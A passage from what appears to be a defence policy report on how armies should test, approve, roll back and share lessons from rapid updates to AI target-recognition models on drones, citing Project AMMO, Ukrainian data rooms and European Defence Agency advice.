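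| Emergency release, with a named person accepting the risk | Most of the testing time | Serious new failures, and exceptions that become routine |

CSIS proposes a version of advance approval for British defence. Retraining on fresh data within the same operating domain would count as routine and follow a faster route. A new network architecture, a new operating domain or a change in the risk would count as material and go through fuller checks. The Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, and each programme's technical and assurance authority would authorise use of the faster route.

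This division is sensible, but it may exclude the most urgent updates. The drone's operating domain already includes cut branches, so retraining on more pictures of them would be routine. New netting is outside the domain, and an update to handle it would be material. An enemy trying to defeat the recogniser will choose something new, so the overnight case will often need an emergency release.

Advance approval also has to prevent a gradual decline in performance. If each update may score up to one percentage point lower than the one before, 20 updates could lower the detection rate from 96 per cent to 76 per cent without breaking the rule. The team should compare every update with the last version that went through full approval, and repeat full approval after a set number of updates.

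The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) urges the Ministry of Defence to become more comfortable with taking risks and rapid development cycles. It makes a good case for quicker decisions, but civilians who have no say in a hurried update bear part of the risk. An emergency release should therefore expire after a day or two, limit the new network to the mission that needs it, and keep the old one available. The person who accepts the risk should see the list of new failures and the tests that nobody had time to run. The army has to settle beforehand who can decide at 04:30 if the risk is too high for a local commander to accept under the ministry's rules.

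### What faster updating has achieved

The US Navy's Project AMMO aims to speed up retraining of the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. Taylor (2024) reports that operators of one such drone had to remove its software and mail it to engineers, who returned it six months later. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, the Navy cut update time by 97 per cent, to a few days, at an exercise in autumn 2023. The project has kept growing since then. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* that the latest contract is worth up to $99.7 million and that the software also monitors how well the models perform in the field and sends out corrections.

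These results concern the speed of updates, and Stone gives no detection rates from before or after one. It was an executive at the supplier who estimated that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week. Some of the original delay evidently came from sending things by post, which the Navy could stop doing without weakening any test. The reports do not establish how much testing fits into those few days, or whether a model retrained on Iranian mines still recognises Russian ones.

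Most of the evidence from Ukraine also concerns updating models. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small data sets so that they can retrain them quickly. Recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data to keep up with Russian camouflage and decoys. Operators can still override these models.

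The fastest documented case is a software fix by the American company Shield AI, described by its co-founder in Defense One's *Pentagon pushes US dronemakers to innovate as quickly as Ukraine does* (2025). When Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted operations in August 2024, engineers in the United States tested a fix on a range the next day and had it in use in Ukraine within 24 hours. The fix did not involve a retrained recogniser, but it suggests that even a one-day update can include a physical test.

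Other experience is less encouraging. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that people still have to modify and train the models for new environments. The institute also describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle and then turning away at the last moment. Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and began producing more drones controlled through fibre-optic cable.

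### Incident reports and withdrawal

An incident report should let someone who was not there reconstruct the error. For the drone, it should record the frame, the score, the model version, the conditions, and which safeguard stopped the error or failed to stop it. Near misses should be reported in the same system as accidents. Operators will report them only if doing so does not damage their careers, particularly when they were partly at fault. The European Defence Agency calls for a "just culture", in which organisations treat people fairly for decisions made under pressure but do not excuse malpractice.

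Staff can withdraw a system for behaving outside acceptable bounds only if the team has defined those bounds in advance. For the drone, one wrongful strike could be enough to justify withdrawal, as could two similar wrong alerts in a week that the operator failed to catch. A failed video search might lead only to a ban on flying in the affected conditions. Switching one drone to its fallback deals with the immediate danger, but every drone with the same network has the same fault, so a withdrawal has to cover all of them.

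Staff then need to recheck the alerts that the faulty version raised. If it flew for ten days and raised 30 alerts a day, there are 300 to check, and commanders may still be relying on some of them. The team should keep a copy of the withdrawn network so that it can reproduce the fault and test the repair. Patrols lose the drone's warnings when the network is withdrawn, so units should practise working without them. Otherwise commanders will be reluctant to switch off a system that they know is faulty.

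### Secrecy and shared learning

A report that the recogniser misses trucks under a certain camouflage net would help every ally that uses a similar network, but it would help the enemy even more. If each army keeps its reports secret, its allies may discover the same fault only after suffering casualties. The European Defence Agency recommends a shared European repository of AI risks and remedies in defence, continually updated with data from real projects. An entry could describe the type of fault and the test that reveals it without naming the unit, the place or the exact net, although leaving out enough detail to make the entry safe may also make it useless.

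Ukraine has partly solved the problem of training data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a secure "Dataroom" in which Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to a similar collection, Avengers AI Labs. Up to 12 British companies may train models there, but the data may not leave Ukraine's protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

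Allies could share failures in the same way. An army that discovers a new type of camouflage could put pictures of it in a protected system, where partners could test their own networks and receive only the number of misses. Each partner would then learn whether its network had a problem without seeing the secret pictures. But if many companies also train on one collection, their networks may all miss the same vehicles. An army that uses a second drone to confirm what the first one detects should therefore find out whether both drones' networks were trained on the same pictures.
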